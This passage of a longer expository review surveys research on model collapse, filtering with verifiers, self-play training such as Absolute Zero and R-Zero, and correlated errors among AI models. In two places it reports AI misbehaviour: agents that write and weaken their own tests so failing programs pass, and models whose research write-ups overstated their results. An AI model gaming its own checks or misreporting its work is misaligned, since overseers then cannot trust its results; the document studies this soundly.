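People's tastes may also change in response to what they see. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model users whose preferences move towards the model's typical output. Without real data, a distinctive output takes over if it already makes up a large enough share of what the model produces and users' tastes are close enough to it. The proof requires a share of more than three-quarters, so it does not show that a small early lead is enough. A large enough share of real data gives a single stable outcome that doesn't depend on the starting point.

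### When the reference is too narrow

Keeping old data doesn't always prevent this kind of narrowing. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) consider institutions, such as hospitals, that cannot share their records. Each hospital can compare synthetic patient records only with its own real ones, so it may discard realistic records of patients it rarely sees. The researchers prove that if a filter always favours outputs close to one target, variety eventually disappears, even when every model trains on all the earlier data.

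Without a filter, the errors in accumulated batches partly cancel, but a biased filter pushes every batch in the same direction. Suppose each filtered batch has half the variance of the pool the model learned from, and ignore any change in the average. The *n*th batch makes up 1/*n* of the new pool, so it multiplies the pool's variance by 1 − 1/(2*n*). The pool then has about 11 per cent of its original variance after 100 generations and 4 per cent after 1,000. The decline becomes very slow but never stops. In Ferbach and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, real images remained a constant share of the training data.

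Qiao and colleagues tested several filters with ten participants who held different, unbalanced sets of real images. They measured variety by *recall*, the share of real images that resemble something the generator can produce. On CIFAR-10, when participants kept the synthetic images closest to the average of their own real images, recall after ten rounds was 0.35, compared with 0.48 for random selection. On photographs of faces, the same filter reached 0.46 and random selection only 0.28, so filtering against a narrow reference isn't always worse than not filtering. Recall was higher, at 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.71 on faces, when participants scored the images jointly without having to exchange their real data.

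### How good a verifier has to be

A verifier does not need to catch every mistake. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) analysed a task with two possible answers to each question. Suppose a model is wrong with probability *p*, and the filter keeps a share *g* of its right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones. With unlimited synthetic data, a simple classifier trained on what remains becomes perfectly accurate if

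$$p<\frac{1}{1+b/g}$$

This is the same as requiring that right answers outnumber wrong ones after filtering. For example, if a model is wrong 60 per cent of the time and the filter keeps 90 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, then out of every 100 answers it keeps 36 right and 18 wrong. With this filter, the condition holds as long as *p* is below 75 per cent, and above that limit the classifier learns the opposite of the truth. Without a filter, the limit would be 50 per cent.

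Feng and colleagues also trained a small neural network to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, a task whose answers a program can check. The network's first answer was within 1 per cent of the truth for 20.2 per cent of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate for 60.4 per cent of matrices. The candidate to which it assigned the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2 per cent, so the network's own probabilities were a poor way to pick out its accurate answers.

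New networks trained on up to ten million unfiltered answers did worse than the original, which had trained on 200,000 correct ones. A perfect check nearly doubled accuracy. An imperfect check also produced a better network than the original, even if it kept all the right answers and about half of the wrong ones, which left about two-thirds of the training answers wrong. The requirement for a majority of right answers seems too strict here, perhaps because an eigenvalue can be wrong in many ways, whereas a two-answer task has only one wrong answer to learn.

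A model that performs a task better doesn't necessarily select better training data for it. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 summarise news articles, then used either Llama-3 or Llama-2 itself to choose summaries for the next round of training. Llama-3 wrote better summaries, but training on its choices gave about the same results as training on a random selection. Training on the summaries to which Llama-2 assigned the highest probability improved on the original model.

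That success seems to contradict Le's results, but Feng and colleagues filtered once, while Le repeated the process for ten generations. Feng's summaries also covered many articles that Llama-2 had not seen in its original fine-tuning, so the articles supplied new human writing. Finally, Feng and colleagues scored summaries by their word overlap with human-written ones, which might not reveal a loss of rare words.

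### Why the gains stop at the verifier's level

A single round with an imperfect verifier involves a trade-off. Rejecting implausible data makes the next model's estimate less erratic, but also pulls it towards the verifier's own mistakes. Yi and colleagues show what happens if the process continues. In the case of a model that estimates a single number, let $m_k$ be its estimate after *k* rounds and *c* the value at the centre of what the verifier considers plausible. Then

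$$E(m_k-c)^2\le \rho^{2k}\,E(m_0-c)^2+\text{sampling error}$$

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The sampling error disappears if the amount of synthetic data kept grows without limit from round to round, so the estimate ends up at *c*, whether or not *c* is correct. A stricter verifier only gets it there faster.

Suppose the true average wingspan of a moth is 50 mm, the model's initial estimate is 47, and the verifier's value is 52. If each round moves the model's estimate a fifth of the remaining distance to 52, the first four rounds give 48, 48.8, 49.4 and almost exactly 50. The fifth round takes the estimate past the true value, and further rounds bring it close to 52. That is still more accurate than 47, but a model that started at 49 would end up less accurate than it began. A developer who stopped the experiment after four rounds would not have seen the decline in accuracy.

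Yi and colleagues tested this on an image generator that had trained on only 500 handwritten digits. The verifiers were classifiers trained on up to 60,000 real digits. In each of 40 rounds, they kept the most realistic tenth of the images for each digit separately, so that digits that are easy to generate wouldn't take over. With the best verifier, a standard measure of distance from real images fell to 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving earlier or got worse. Even the best verifier tended to reject harder examples, which Yi and colleagues consider one reason for the remaining gap.

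This is a large improvement, but the verifier had learned from 120 times as many real images as the generator, so information from human data still reached the lineage through decisions about which images to keep.

The requirement for a growing amount of data also has some experimental support. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that models trained on outputs chosen by a reward model first improved and then got worse when each round used the same amount of data. They were generally more resistant to collapse when the amount increased from round to round.

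How far a model can improve itself therefore depends heavily on what checks its output. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found the strongest improvement where formal verifiers check the output and the weakest where models assess their own. Developers use such verifiers both to filter training sets and to provide rewards in reinforcement learning.

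### Correcting outputs instead of discarding them

Repairing a bad output is closer to what a critical learner does. Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, analyse an ideal corrector that replaces part of the synthetic data with output from the best model the lineage could learn. For a correction of strength γ, the replaced share is γ/(1 + γ). Their condition for stability extends the one that Bertrand and colleagues found for uncorrected data:

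$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right)<\frac{1+\gamma}{2+\gamma}$$

As before, λ is the number of synthetic examples for each real one. Without correction, the right-hand side is 1/2, as in the original condition. It rises to 2/3 if the corrector replaces half the synthetic data, and approaches 1 as the correction gets stronger.

No real corrector has access to the best possible model, so Gillman and colleagues used a physics simulator to correct the output of a generator that produced human movements from written descriptions. After 50 generations without correction, the movements were physically impossible and didn't match the descriptions. When the simulator made each synthetic movement physically possible, the generator avoided collapse even with as many synthetic examples as real ones. However, a simulator like this can't check whether a movement matches its description.

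### What a filter cannot supply

A filter can only choose among the outputs a model has produced, whereas correction can introduce one that the model would not have produced. In the eigenvalue task, all 50 candidates were wrong for about 40 per cent of the matrices, so even a perfect filter could not have found a correct answer for those. Generating more candidates helps only if the model is reasonably likely to give the right answer. If it does so once in a million attempts, about a million candidates are needed to get one correct answer.

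Repeated rounds relax this limit somewhat, because each new model is trained on what the last filter kept. Similarly, dog breeders can produce dogs larger than any they started with, even though they can choose only among the puppies born in each generation. But this works only if the intermediate steps towards the goal also pass the filter.

A filter can also restore a lost fact if the model can still guess it. In Le's invented world of 50 cities, a model that has forgotten where someone lives will name the right city about once in 50 random guesses. Checking the guesses against the person's current address would pick out the right one, if somebody had recorded that address. Random guessing would not recover a forgotten ten-digit telephone number, because that would take about ten billion attempts.

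## Self-play and self-set problems without new human data

Game-playing programs improved through repeated selection years before anyone tried this with language models. DeepMind's AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver et al., 2017), started with random weights and the rules, and trained without human games. For any position, its neural network gives each move a probability and predicts who will win. A search then plays out many continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. After each game, training adjusts the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search selected, and its prediction of the winner towards the actual result. The next search uses this improved network, so it finds better moves again.

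AlphaZero learned through *self-play*, in which a model supplies its own opponents or problems. This worked partly because the rules acted as a verifier, as they had for AlphaGo Zero, and partly because the opponent was always about as strong as AlphaZero, so the games were neither too hard nor too easy. Later programs extended self-play to the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, as *SPADE* (2026) recounts. A language model answering questions has no opponent and no final score, so researchers had to find substitutes for both.

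### How a model sets and solves its own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model both set and solve problems about short Python programs, because a computer can run a program to get its output. To set a problem, the model reads a few from earlier rounds, then writes a different program and an input for it. The system runs the program twice and rejects it if it crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs. Each accepted program comes with an input and the correct output.

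Each problem hides the program, its input or its output. The model may have to work out the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. Python checks every answer. Any input that gives the right output counts as correct, and Python also tests the model's programs on pairs the model has not seen.

The model attempts each problem several times. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a wrong answer earns −0.5. Setting a problem earns 1 − *p*, where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, but it earns nothing if the attempts all succeed or all fail. Setting a problem that the model solves one time in ten therefore earns 0.9. *Reinforcement learning* then adjusts the model's weights to make outputs with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, and the adjusted model sets the next batch of problems.

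Difficulty matters because in this kind of training the model learns from differences between its attempts at a problem. If ten attempts all succeed, none is better than average and there is nothing to reinforce. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. This is 0.25 when half the attempts succeed, 0.09 when one in ten does, and zero when all or none do.

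Zhao and colleagues tested the models on human-written coding and maths problems. The combined score rose from 35.0 to 40.7 for a model with three billion weights, from 40.2 to 50.4 for one with seven billion, and from 40.1 to 53.3 for one with 14 billion. On problems like those the models had set themselves, the two larger models were still improving after 200 training steps, while the smallest had levelled off. The seven-billion model's maths score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had trained only on programs. It also beat the best comparable model trained on human-written problems by 1.8 points.

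"Zero data" here means no new human problems. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, but the models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code. The gains also depended heavily on the starting model. The results above came from Alibaba's Qwen models, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human maths problems.

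### When the model also decides what is correct

Many questions have no program that can check the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote instead of Python. It starts with two copies of one language model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the *label*, which training treats as correct. The Challenger gets the most reward when half the Solver's answers match the label, and loses reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch.

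In each round, the Challenger trains first, then writes 8,000 questions. Huang and colleagues keep the questions where three to seven of the ten answers agree, then train the Solver to give the majority answer. The loop is strictly closed, except for what the starting model had learned from people.

The table shows the average score on seven maths tests for a model with four billion weights. It also shows how many of the labels were right, according to Google's Gemini. In the last two columns, a single model played both roles.

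| Round | Two copies: score | Two copies: labels right | One model: score | One model: labels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | – | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. Some of it didn't depend on training the Challenger, since questions from an untrained copy raised the score to 45.0. A smaller model, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked after one round and then declined.

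The labels scored higher with GPT-4o as the judge than with Gemini, but their accuracy still fell, from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third. One reason is that the questions got harder. The Solver from the first round answered 59 per cent of that round's questions correctly but only 47 per cent of the third round's. Voting still helped in the third round, when single answers from the Solver that chose the labels were right only 45 per cent of the time.

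Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the decline. They point out that the smallest model peaked when 71 per cent of its labels were right, while the largest was still improving at 49 per cent. That comparison is a little misleading, since the smallest model got worse only in the next two rounds, when 53 and then 51 per cent of its labels were right. But label accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because a model with 1.7 billion weights lost about two points in a round when 52 per cent of its labels were right, then regained one point when only 45 per cent were.

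Self-set problems can still be useful preparation for training on human ones. Training the four-billion-parameter model on a set of human maths problems raised its score to 49.0, about as much as self-play did. Self-play followed by training on the human problems raised it to 51.3.

By late 2026, researchers had extended the approach to other tasks. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, which writes code to draw pictures for the solver to reason about. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that look up answers with a search engine, and *LongZero* (2026) covers reasoning over long texts. The gains still tend to stop early. *SQL-Zero* (2026) trained models to write database queries over three rounds. The accuracy of a three-billion-parameter model went from 43.7 to 45.3 to 44.0 per cent, and that of a seven-billion-parameter model from 57.4 to 58.0 to 58.4 per cent. The researchers considered all the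 changes after the first round too small to be meaningful.

### Why the gains stop

Problems become alike because the setter earns the same reward for a slight variation on a successful problem as for a new idea. Without the penalty for repetition, R-Zero's best score fell from 49.1 to 45.8. But the penalty compares only wording. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that R-Zero's Challenger stops producing usefully different problems early in training, and that standard measures of varied wording fail to detect this. Its proposed remedy is to forbid the Challenger from using certain words, so that it can't keep reusing the same phrases. Training can't undo the ban, as it could if the words were only made less likely.

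Reinforcement learning also narrows the range of the solver's answers. Researchers measure this by entropy, which is zero when a model always produces the same continuation. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30 per cent of the time and by method B 10 per cent of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. Both methods always give the right answer. In the simplest form of training, each small step raises a right answer's score in proportion to how often the model already gives it, so A gains faster than B. By the time errors have fallen to 5 per cent, the model uses A about 87 per cent of the time, and its use of B has dropped from 10 per cent to 8.

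Chance makes this worse. R-Zero trains on five attempts at each question, so a method that the model uses 2 per cent of the time has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing among them, and training can't reward what the model didn't try. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a simple relationship between entropy *H* and performance *R* in training runs that did nothing to preserve variety:

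$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

Here *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data. Performance improves as entropy falls, but it can't exceed *b* − *a*, the limit at zero entropy, when the model has no different answers left to compare.

Errors shared by the setter, solver and judge are harder to detect. If a model makes the same mistake in six out of ten attempts, a majority vote will usually select it as the correct answer, and training then makes the mistake more common. Separating the setter and solver in R-Zero helped, as the table shows, but both started as copies of the same model, with the same errors.

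Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, tried to measure when a self-play loop runs out of useful problems. They add up how much better the model predicts each token of training text after training than when it first saw that token. The total is small for trivial problems, which the model could predict from the start, and for random noise, which it never learns to predict. It is large only for text with patterns that this particular model can learn.

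When Liu and colleagues ran a version of Absolute Zero for several rounds, this total fluctuated sharply instead of growing. The solver got worse and the problems became repetitive. They recommend letting the setter and judge learn from the improved solver, giving the model more capacity as problems get harder, and having it look for outside information. Their experiments were small and didn't test whether these changes work together. They also acknowledge that the measure is new, and that a pattern a model can learn may be useless for the task.

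### Agents that write their own tests

A system can also improve by rewriting a program instead of its own weights. Most research on self-improvement uses a fixed outside evaluator, according to Chen and colleagues. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment without one, in which language models wrote programs to play five Atari games. Over ten rounds, each model could rewrite both its program and the tests that measured how well the program played. The researchers separately ran the programs in games that the models never saw.

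Seven models played the five games, and all 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the models' own tests. In the hidden games, 15 of the 35 did worse than random play. GPT-5.5's programs got perfect scores on its own tests for all five games, yet its Pong program lost the hidden game by the maximum 21 points. The hidden games were harder in ways the models could not have observed, such as sometimes repeating the previous action. This explains part of the gap, but not why some programs did worse than random play.

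In some of the failures, programs lost skill they had gained. One DeepSeek program for Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, reached 17.6 points in the hidden games. It fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while passing nearly every test the model had written. Stricter rules for the tests didn't reliably help. The researchers tried forbidding models to weaken their tests and, separately, requiring each program to beat a trivial opponent. Under each rule, four of the six models had worse final Breakout scores than with no rule.

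The researchers then added a hidden check that compared each new program with the current one and rejected the new one if it was clearly worse. The model received only the decision to accept or reject its program. Final Breakout scores improved for all six models, in one case from 7.9 to 30.0. Showing the models the check's scores generally reduced the benefit, probably because they could then adapt to the check.

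These results may overstate the effect of the hidden check itself, because it also let models return to an earlier program. In a smaller comparison where every model proposed the same number of programs, the average final score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when models could return to earlier programs using their own tests, and 15.4 with the hidden check. Most of the gain there came from keeping good programs. But in the main experiment, models that could return to earlier programs using their own tests still did much worse than models with the hidden check, so both the check and the ability to return seem to matter.

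The researchers also give a limit on any judgement that uses only what the model can see. Let α be the chance of rejecting a good change and β the chance of accepting a bad one. Then

$$\alpha+\beta\ge 1-TV$$

where *TV* is the largest difference in the probability of any observation between good and bad changes. If it is 0.2, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.8. A judge might reject 40 per cent of good changes and accept 40 per cent of bad ones, and more careful thought about the same evidence couldn't improve on that total. New evidence could.

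### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

A good verifier prevents many of these errors, but researchers disagree about whether training with one teaches a model anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. It used *pass@k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts.

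Suppose, for example, that before training a model solves one problem half the time and another 1 per cent of the time. After training, it might always solve the first and never the second.

| | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.5% | 96% |
| After training | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer find a solution that the original could. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes models better at choosing among solutions they could already produce. Several of them also worked on Absolute Zero, so they weren't opponents of the method.

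There were two main replies. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues objected that a model with hundreds of attempts at a maths problem can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. When they also required correct reasoning, the trained models kept their advantage. *ProRL* (2025) describes a model with 1.5 billion weights trained for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems. The model learned to solve some puzzles that the original model never solved, even with the most attempts tested, and it improved most where the original was weakest.

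These results are compatible if short training on familiar problems mainly sharpens a model's existing abilities, while longer training on varied problems can add new ones. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still listed reliance on memorised knowledge among the reasons that scores can rise without the model learning new structure. They cite *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao, Li and colleagues improved the maths scores of some Qwen models by rewarding answers at random. The largest gains in Absolute Zero and R-Zero also came from Qwen models, so some of the apparent learning from self-play may be existing knowledge becoming easier to use.

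The distinction matters less for long solutions. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. Although the model can already do each step, it would need about 10³⁰ attempts to produce the whole proof, so in practice it would never succeed. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95 per cent per step, it would succeed about once in 170 attempts.

### Can a closed system gain information?

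Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, argued more generally against unlimited self-improvement. The argument, in its original form from early 2026, was that collapse is inevitable if the share of outside signal in training shrinks towards zero. Zenil reasoned that predictions of runaway AI progress assume this decline, because they describe systems that need less and less outside help.

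A revised version of the paper is more careful. If each generation mixes a share $\alpha_t$ of the original data with its own output, and sampling error is negligible, the fraction of the initial error left after *t* generations is

$$(1-\alpha_0)(1-\alpha_1)\cdots(1-\alpha_{t-1})$$

If the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the fraction of the error remaining after *t* steps is 1/(*t* + 1), so the error approaches zero even though the outside share does too. The error never falls below half its starting value if the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A shrinking share therefore doesn't make collapse inevitable, because the outcome depends on the total correction over time.

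A simpler point in the paper still holds after this change. A model trained only to match its predecessor's output can at best copy it exactly, so any improvement has to come from some other goal or check.

Zenil counts simulators, experiments and proof checkers as outside signal, and did so in the original version too. AlphaZero is therefore not a counterexample to the argument, and neither is Absolute Zero, which checks answers by running Python code. R-Zero is closer to the loop the argument describes, and its first-round gain shows that even a vote among a model's own answers can help for a while.

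Information theory may seem to rule out more than this. Let *M* be an unknown fact about the world, *D* everything a system has to work with, and *Y* anything it computes from *D*. The *data-processing inequality* states that

$$I(M;Y)\le I(M;D)$$

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. No amount of thinking can tell a model where somebody moved last week if nothing in its data bears on the question. But the inequality puts no limit on how much of the information already in *D* a system can learn to use.

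Zenil illustrates this with a search, which we can picture as looking for a coin in one of 1,024 closed boxes. The contents of the boxes completely determine the coin's position, which takes 10 bits to state. A searcher starts with none of this information and gains 5.5 bits on average by opening half the boxes, although their contents haven't changed. Similarly, in mathematics the axioms already determine whether a proof is valid, but finding the proof can take centuries.

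A model can set problems that it can't yet solve if they are easier to create than to solve. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard, so a model can choose the primes, set their product as the problem and keep the primes as the correct answer. Liu and colleagues use a similar difference in difficulty to explain how self-play can teach a model something without new data.

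A proof checker gives a model no information about the world either. It is a short program that follows fixed rules, which the model could in principle follow itself. It is useful because it doesn't make the same mistakes as the model. With such a checker, a closed population could keep discovering consequences of its rules for a very long time, but it would never learn about outside events, such as a minister's resignation.

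### New mathematics and new training methods

In 2026, AI systems found many such consequences that people had missed. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes one of the most surprising. Multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers in the obvious way takes about *n*³ operations. Decades of human work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true minimum to be 2. Maier reports that OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, in October, and that outside researchers have since proved the result themselves. OpenAI's November paper adds an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in the proof checker Lean.

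A model that only repeated the prevailing opinion in its training text would have favoured 2, so the result is strong evidence against Zenil's original claim that current generative AI can only recombine what people have written. Another case is the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) notes that the example is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The model must therefore have narrowed the search in some useful way.

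These models learned the concepts and techniques of mathematics from human text, and people posed the problems and recognised their importance. The discoveries show that a trained model can find results people hadn't found when it can check its answers. They don't show whether a lineage of models trained mainly on its own discoveries would keep making new ones, or would be able to identify questions worth asking.

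AI research is a harder test because checking an idea means training a model, which costs money and gives a less certain answer than a proof. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both had real experimental results to guide them, so a lack of outside feedback doesn't explain their failure. Even with those results, their write-ups overstated what they had achieved. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

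## Number, variety and contact among AI systems

A developer can run a million copies of a model at once. In Henrich's equation, a million learners could keep a skill whose ratio of copying loss to variation (α/β) is as high as about 14.4, compared with 8.9 for 4,000 people. But the equation assumes that learners make independent errors, and agents that share one set of weights will often make the same errors.

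### When a thousand learners count as four

Suppose that each learner's result has a part that everyone shares and a part of its own. Let ρ be the correlation between any two learners' results, and measure results in standard deviations from the average. Learner *i* then gets

$$x_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,S+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_i$$

where *S* is the shared part, such as a misconception that every copy has, and $e_i$ is the learner's own part. Both are random numbers from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Picking the best learner does nothing about *S*, because it is the same for everybody. If the best of *N* independent learners is on average $m_N$ above the mean, the best of *N* correlated ones is only $\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_N$ above it.

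For 1,000 independent learners, $m_N$ is 3.24. A correlation of 0.9 reduces this to 1.03, which is what four independent learners would achieve.

| Correlation between learners | Best of 1,000, in standard deviations above the mean | Independent learners with the same expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.90 | about 320 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | about 56 |
| 0.77 | 1.55 | about 10 |
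| 0.9 | 1.03 | about 4 |
| 0.99 | 0.32 | fewer than 2 |

Adding more copies of an AI system does little to make up for a lack of variety. A million learners with a correlation of 0.9 do only about as well as ten independent ones.

The 0.9 is illustrative, not measured. In Henrich's model, learners can find a better teacher only through errors they don't share, so the useful part of β falls to 32 per cent of its former value. If α stays the same, α/β roughly triples. The easy skill in the earlier example would then need about four million learners to maintain it, instead of 83 independent ones. The hard skill would need more than 50 billion instead of 1,670.

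Copies of one model can behave differently because random sampling varies their answers and a developer can give them different instructions, tools or data. Like the repeated attempts in Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue task, extra copies help with mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, but not with a mistake that the weights produce every time.

### Do different developers' models make different mistakes?

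A developer could try to reduce the correlation by combining models from several companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how much this helps with nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had given counted as correct.

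For *k* voters whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. Kohli estimated that nine independent voters of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

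People often disagree about these sentence pairs, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. But the models also counted as only two votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

Kohli's formula gives 1.1, not four, for the 1,000 learners with a correlation of 0.9. The numbers differ because averaging answers in a vote leaves their shared error in place however many voters there are, while choosing the best answer makes use of the differences between answers. A population with a reliable verifier therefore gains more from the same variety than one that decides by majority vote.

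Correlations are even stronger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Excluding questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made almost no difference. Earlier studies of human forecasters usually found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3, but they used different questions. Part of any such correlation comes from surprising events, which push everyone's errors in the same direction, so a fair comparison would need people and models to answer the same questions.

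In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a test question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the paper's conclusion that the group collectively knows the answers seems too generous. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

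Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models give the same answer more often when both are wrong. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them. Faulty answer keys could explain some of the general pattern, since two good models will give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. To the extent that faulty keys don't explain it, the errors that remain as models improve are the ones that another model is least likely to catch.

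### Similar ideas in different words

Many requests have no single right answer, so researchers measure how similar the answers are to one another. They usually use an *embedding* model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two identical texts have a similarity of 1 and a distance of 0.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real users' questions. Answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models, while answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

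Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will look alike on this measure. Even answers that expressed different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief, typically had a similarity of about 0.7, so much of the apparent convergence comes from answering the same question. The shared question doesn't explain all of it, though. In Jiang and colleagues' data, repeated answers from a single model exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas did.

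Counting the ideas directly avoids the problem with embeddings. When 43 models each wrote 50 metaphors involving time, 90 per cent of the answers mentioned a river, and the next most common comparison, a thief, appeared in under 5 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so we can't tell whether the models' answers are unusually narrow without giving people the same task. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics in the study.

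In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) asked 102 people and seven models from different developers to list creative uses for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants. Individually, the models' ideas were about as original as people's. But the models' lists were more alike, with an average distance of 0.46 between two models' lists, compared with 0.74 between two people's. Telling the models to be as bold as possible and promising them $200 for the highest score raised their average distance to only 0.58. Seven models are a small sample, and all date from 2024 or earlier, but the gap is large and also appeared in two other creativity tests.

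It is less clear whether models are becoming more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When they asked for creative uses of objects, the average distance between models from different developers fell from about 0.50 for the earliest releases to below 0.40 for the latest. On the requests from Jiang and colleagues' study, the distance fell only from 0.34 to just above 0.32.

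Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, used 25 measures instead of one. They compared five families of models from 2024 to 2026, using one release per family each year. The embedding distance between families fell by 10 per cent, in line with Patel and colleagues' result. But a sentence-by-sentence comparison of content, which matched human judgements of meaning better, showed the families moving 9.6 per cent further apart. The families also diverged on most of the other measures that changed significantly, especially in how they ended their answers.

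A distinctive closing line does little to help a self-training population, because it does not give the next generation another attempt at a problem. The sentence-level result matters more, but the change is small, and differences in answer length, which grew by about a third over the same period, may explain some of it. The trend within each family is clearer. Answers from a single model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, so a lineage that trains on its own output now starts with less variety than it would have in 2024.

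None of this shows that models became similar by learning from one another. Many of them trained on the same human text, including parts of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Later training can also make models more similar. Qiu and colleagues compared two models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at successive stages of training. The distance between the models' answers was 0.25 after training to imitate example answers, and fell to 0.17 after training towards preferred answers. The Allen Institute for AI made both models, so their training may have been more alike than that of rival companies' models.

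### What models gain from one another's data

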